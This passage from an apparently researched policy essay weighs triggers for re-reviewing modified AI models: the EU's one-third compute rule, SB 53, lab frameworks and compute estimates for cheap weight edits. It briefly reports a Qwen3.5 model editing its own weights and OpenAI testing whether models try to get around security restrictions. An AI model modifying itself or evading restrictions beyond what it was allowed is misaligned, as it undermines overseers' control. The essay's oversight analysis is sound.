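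The Commission reasons that modifying a model usually means training it on more data, and that each extra token takes more computation in a larger model. A relative threshold therefore treats large and small models alike. The Commission also expects a modification that reaches the threshold to change a model's systemic risk in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee. This suggests that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications.

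The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently pass the threshold. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 5.5 trillion tokens beyond the 18 trillion used for Qwen2.5, an increase of about 31%. That would have fallen just short of the one-third threshold even if another company had done the training.

The legal duties that follow from a change depend on who makes it as well as what it is. If Alibaba quantizes or merges its own model, the Commission regards the result as the same model, and Alibaba has to keep the documentation up to date. If someone else produces an identical file, the one-third rule applies, and that person will almost certainly have no duties as a provider. A modifier who passes the threshold normally has to document only the modification and its data. If the original model has systemic risk, however, that modifier also has to notify the Commission and take on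 the duties that come with that risk.

The rule is harder to apply to a chain of modifications, such as the one that led to CalmeRys-78B-Orpo-v0.1. If three people each added 20% to a model's training compute, none of them would exceed the threshold, but together they would add 60%. The Commission's rules for modifiers don't cover this case.

These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Because the one-third figure is only an indicator, the guidelines leave some room for a modification that uses little compute but has a large effect to make the modifier a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is firmer. It states that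 modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute.

### California's rules

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any fine-tuning by the same developer. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report.

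The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a modified model needs a new report. This lets a company choose criteria that suit its models, but two companies could treat the same change differently.

SB 53 doesn't apply to most people who modify someone else's model. The law defines a frontier developer as a person or company that has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a frontier model. Someone who downloads a frontier model and edits a few thousand weights doesn't meet that definition, regardless of how the edit changes the model.

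An older California law has a broader trigger. Developers of generative AI must publish information about their training data before a public release, and again before releasing a substantial modification, defined as an update that materially changes how the system works or performs. Astra's edit of Qwen3.5-0.8B might qualify, because it changes performance in thinking mode so much. But the law requires only a description of the data, and the edit used hardly any, so the description would explain little of what changed.

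### When laboratories test again

OpenAI's most recent account of its reviews, *Managing frontier AI risk* (published on 18 November 2026), ties them to how it is about to use a model. The document divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a model must pass a safety review, covering both the model and its safeguards, before it enters the next stage.

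A model can need a new review even if nobody has changed its weights, because each stage of deployment brings new risks. In internal deployment, employees use the model outside its sandbox, where it can reach the internet and the company's source code and internal messages. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of past programming sessions to see how it tends to behave. Before a public release, OpenAI runs more evaluations, and outside organisations test the most capable models.

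OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues for another trigger, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A direct weight edit involves no such run, so it wouldn't trigger this requirement.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closer to addressing modified models. It covers incremental updates that prove much more capable than expected. It also covers changes in how OpenAI offers a model, such as publishing its weights, if the earlier assessment no longer fits. These rules may soon change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company considered its rules outdated and was rewriting them.

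OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for advanced models. Under it, the company records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement. Companies that sign the code of practice also agree to update their report on a model if its capabilities change materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computation per answer. This commitment could cover a direct edit or repeated layers, but only when the original provider makes the change.

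Other laboratories have used both compute and time to decide when to reassess a model. In 2024, Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which also counts gains from better training methods, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation improvements. Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised their policies. Counting time helps account for people learning to get more out of a model even when its weights stay the same.

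### The computation behind Astra's edit

Astra's edit of Qwen3.5-0.8B shows how far a cheap modification can fall below the one-third threshold. To estimate a transformer's training compute C, the European Commission gives this formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter to run the model on a token and four more to calculate gradients. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens. If Qwen3.5-0.8B has 0.8 billion parameters and was trained on the same number of tokens, its training took 6 × (0.8 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) = 1.7 × 10²³ operations, and a third of that is 5.8 × 10²².

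Astra used 50 forward passes, each on a batch of texts or problems. If every batch had 256 problems and every answer ran to the full 32,768 tokens, the model would have processed about 420 million tokens. At two operations per weight per token, that is 6.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about 1/86,000 of the threshold. This estimate leaves out the extra computation for attention in long answers, but even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would still be thousands of times below the threshold.

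The total is much smaller if it leaves out running the model to check an edit. For a model without systemic risk, it arguably should, because the Commission counts only computation that contributes directly to changing the parameters. Finding the loop direction meant running the model on eight short texts, which would take 2.6 × 10¹² operations at 200 tokens each. Calculating the new weights would add about half a million.

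| What the estimate includes | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the direction and calculating the new weights | 2.6 × 10¹² | 1 in 22 billion |
| All 50 forward passes | 6.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1 in 86,000 |
| The forward passes and Astra's own work | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ | 1 in 2,800 |
| The one-third threshold | 5.8 × 10²² | 1 |

The estimates illustrate how the measure works and are not a legal finding about Qwen3.5-0.8B or the people who edited it.

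The edit that the 27-billion-weight Qwen3.5 made to itself gives a similar result. Fan and colleagues report that the sessions behind its largest gains each ran for a few hours on a single graphics processor. The Commission's other formula suits this case:

C = N × L × H × U

The number of operations is N × L × H × U, where N is the number of processors, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed in operations per second and U the share of that speed actually used. One processor running for five hours at 40% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second would perform 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. If the model was trained on 36 trillion tokens, a third of its training compute is 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, about 270,000 times as much. The best edit still raised accuracy on new problems by 6.6 points.

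### Whether the editing model's own computation counts

The table's third row depends on a guess that Astra, whose size isn't public, used a trillion weights for each token and processed ten million tokens during the work. That gives 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 30 times as many as the forward passes. Astra would have had to process about 29 billion tokens to reach the threshold on its own.

The guidelines provide some basis for counting this work. For models with systemic risk, the Commission's general rule is to count all computation that contributed to a model's capabilities. If a developer uses another model to generate private training data, the computation counts even for data the developer discards. Astra's search similarly proposed many edits and discarded most of them.

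But the Commission excludes experiments that help only through what people learn from them, and the training of a larger model from which a smaller one is distilled. If a human researcher had found the loop direction, nobody would have counted the researcher's thinking as computation. Barry's linear program also produced an edit about as good as Astra's with a few minutes of computation. Now that Takehi and colleagues have published the edited weights, anyone can copy them without repeating the search.

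Counting Astra's work would therefore measure how much work it took to find the edit, which is a poor guide to what the edited model can do. The figure would be useful in a record of the edit's history, but it is a poor trigger for a review. Whether to count such work separately is hardly an issue for the 27B model, because it edited itself and its reasoning was presumably included in the processor time already counted.

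Merging two checkpoints by averaging their weights takes very little computation, even if training them took a great deal. The Commission counts the computation used to train the original weights toward a merged model's total training compute. It doesn't specify whether someone who merges another person's models must also count that computation as part of the modification. If they must, they could pass the threshold without training anything.

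### The case against a compute trigger and the reply

A compute threshold works if larger effects require more computation. This is roughly true of training on new data, the case the Commission had in mind, but not of methods that avoid retraining. Layer repetition uses no training compute because it changes no weights, and quantization by simple rounding uses none either.

In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues made a broader version of this argument in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed ways to improve a finished model, including better prompts, tools, software that lets a model work in several steps, and methods for choosing the best of many answers. They compared these techniques by estimating each one's compute-equivalent gain. A technique has a gain of five if it raises a score as much as training the model with five times the compute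 would.

Most of the techniques improved results on the benchmarks used to test them by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by as much as a more than 20-fold increase. Where fine-tuning was involved, it typically cost less than 1% of the original training. A modification exactly at the Commission's threshold brings total training compute to only 1.33 times the original amount. A technique worth five times the compute can therefore fall far below a threshold meant to catch significant changes.

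Davidson and colleagues made these estimates without running experiments of their own, and a technique that helps greatly on one task may do nothing for another. They looked mainly at tools and ways of using models, which may produce larger gains than editing or rearranging weights.

Defenders of a compute threshold can reply that most measured gains from changing a model without retraining are small or recover an ability it already had. Astra's edit gained about four points when each model ran in its better mode, and the average gains from repeating layers and merging were mostly around a point or less. A rule that ignored these changes would miss few real increases in ability. It would also spare thousands of people who shrink, merge or adapt models for ordinary purposes from paperwork and tests they couldn't afford. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review that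 researchers and businesses favour open models partly because they can combine and fine-tune them. Anyone who has trained a model can estimate the computation in a few minutes, without choosing a benchmark.

The reply is strong for typical derivatives of small models. It is weaker for a model already close to a dangerous level of ability, where a gain of a few points could matter. The distinction between adding and recovering ability also matters less to a safety review than to a claim about progress. If a model can plan a cyberattack only after someone stops its reasoning from looping, the attack is just as harmful as it would be if the change had added the ability. A reviewer who missed that ability did not test the original model well enough, which is a reason to improve the first review as well as to repeat it later. Later changes can also weaken a model's safeguards.

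### Triggers based on capability, kind of change or use

A capability trigger would require a new review when a modified model does much better than the original or reaches a set threshold. A threshold is usually more relevant to safety, because raising a tiny model's mathematics score from 8% to 48% creates no obvious danger, while a much smaller gain could take a frontier model past a threshold. OpenAI's framework uses thresholds such as whether a model can help a novice create a known biological threat.

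Capability is hard to measure reliably without a lot of testing. Suppose a rule required a review after a gain of three points. If one model is right and the other wrong on 30% of problems, a tester would need about 5,100 problems to get a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 1.5 points for the gain. The result would also depend on the settings, as it did for Astra's edit, so the rule would have to require testing each model under the best settings found for it.

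Testing in two steps would reduce the cost. Under OpenAI's framework, the company first runs automated evaluations that can help rule out a dangerous level of ability. If those don't rule it out, the company considers further evidence, such as expert testing. A person who modifies a small model could run the automated tests, but few could pay for the rest. The Commission says it will keep looking for criteria other than compute that smaller organisations could apply, and may use benchmarks in future when deciding whether a model counts as general-purpose.

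A trigger based on the kind of change is easier to apply. A regulator could, for example, exempt quantization and require tests after further training or a direct edit. But the kind of change doesn't reliably predict its effect. The 27B model improved itself by editing its weights, while the 9B model's edit to its own weights reduced its score to zero. New methods that fit none of the categories would also keep appearing, as direct edits already have on Hugging Face.

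A trigger based on use applies when someone gives a model a new task or when a change affects a task that people rely on. Under the AI Act, someone who changes the purpose of an AI system (a product built around a model) so that it falls into a high-risk category, such as screening job applicants, takes on the provider's duties for that system. This puts responsibility on the person who knows how the system will be used, but it doesn't help with users who hide a harmful purpose.

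Here is how the four triggers would apply to some changes to released models. For the third column, any change to the stored weights counts:

| Change | More than a third of the compute | Changed weights | Higher measured capability | Affected use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's edit of Qwen3.5-0.8B | No | Yes | Depends on the mode | Yes, if people use thinking mode |
| 4-bit copy of a 32B reasoning model | No | Yes | No | Only if small losses matter |
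| Merge that stops grading medical harm correctly | No | Yes | No | Yes, if a program needs the grades |
| Turning thinking off in Qwen3.5-0.8B | No | No | Yes, in mathematics | Yes, if people need mathematics |

Review triggers based on compute or capability are most likely to miss merges. Choudhary and colleagues' linear merge lost most of one parent's accuracy at grading harm. The merge took almost no computation and didn't make the model more dangerous in general, but a hospital that depended on the grades would need to know about the loss. Whoever builds a product around a modified model is in the best position to test for such losses. So is a host that changes a model's precision or serving software, because only the host knows when it made the change.

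### Leaving a margin at first release

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw the model after a bad test result. OpenAI's system for research jobs can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to 日本時事新聞. Withdrawal is much less effective once the weights are published. Alibaba could delete the official files of Qwen3.5-0.8B, but it has no way to find the other copies or to stop people running and sharing them.

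The European Commission can make a provider recall a model from the market. Such an order could remove the files from official pages and commercial hosts, but not the copies people have already downloaded. Until the weights are published, the developer can decide not to release them. A new review after that can't undo the release, but it can warn people and guide the next one.

Davidson and colleagues recommended that developers leave a safety buffer to allow for later improvements. Suppose a score of 60 on some test would indicate a dangerous ability, and a model scores 52 with the best methods its developer can find. If the developer expects later methods to add up to ten points, it should treat the model as if it had scored 62 and hold back the weights or change its plans. A model that scored 45 would still be below 60 after a ten-point gain.

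The buffer has to last longer for an open-weight model. A company that keeps its weights private needs the buffer to last only until its next round of tests, perhaps a few months later. People may keep improving a published model for years, and nobody can forecast their methods that far ahead.

Developers can replace part of the guesswork with experiments. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Eric Wallace and colleagues, describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to estimate how dangerous someone else could make gpt-oss-120b before the company released it in August 2025. They fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to web browsing, and in cybersecurity, with practice on hacking competitions. They then compared the fine-tuned models with other open and closed models.

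Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. The trained gpt-oss may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. Testing the model after this training gives much stronger evidence than testing it as released, because the researchers had more computing power and expertise than most people who might try to misuse it.

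The test covers only the methods the researchers tried. A similar test today could add direct edits, repeated layers, merges with other public models, longer token limits and many attempts at each problem. Most of these cost much less than fine-tuning. Under its current framework, OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, which allows for what such tests miss. The company has also treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they had.

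A margin can be too large as well as too small. If developers assumed that any technique might multiply a model's ability, they could never publish weights, and the public would lose useful models because of gains that might not occur. Results from modified models can help set the margin. For example, the edits that Astra kept for the 9B model in Hu and colleagues' searches added at most three points. A developer could use this figure as a starting estimate for direct edits, then raise it if its own model loses many answers to loops or token limits.

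This approach leaves most of the safety testing to the original developer, which has the money, the expertise and the last chance to keep the weights private. People who work with the model later still have some duties. Someone who discovers that an edit that takes little compute greatly increases a dangerous ability may be the only person who knows, although under the one-third rule they would have no duty as a provider to report it.
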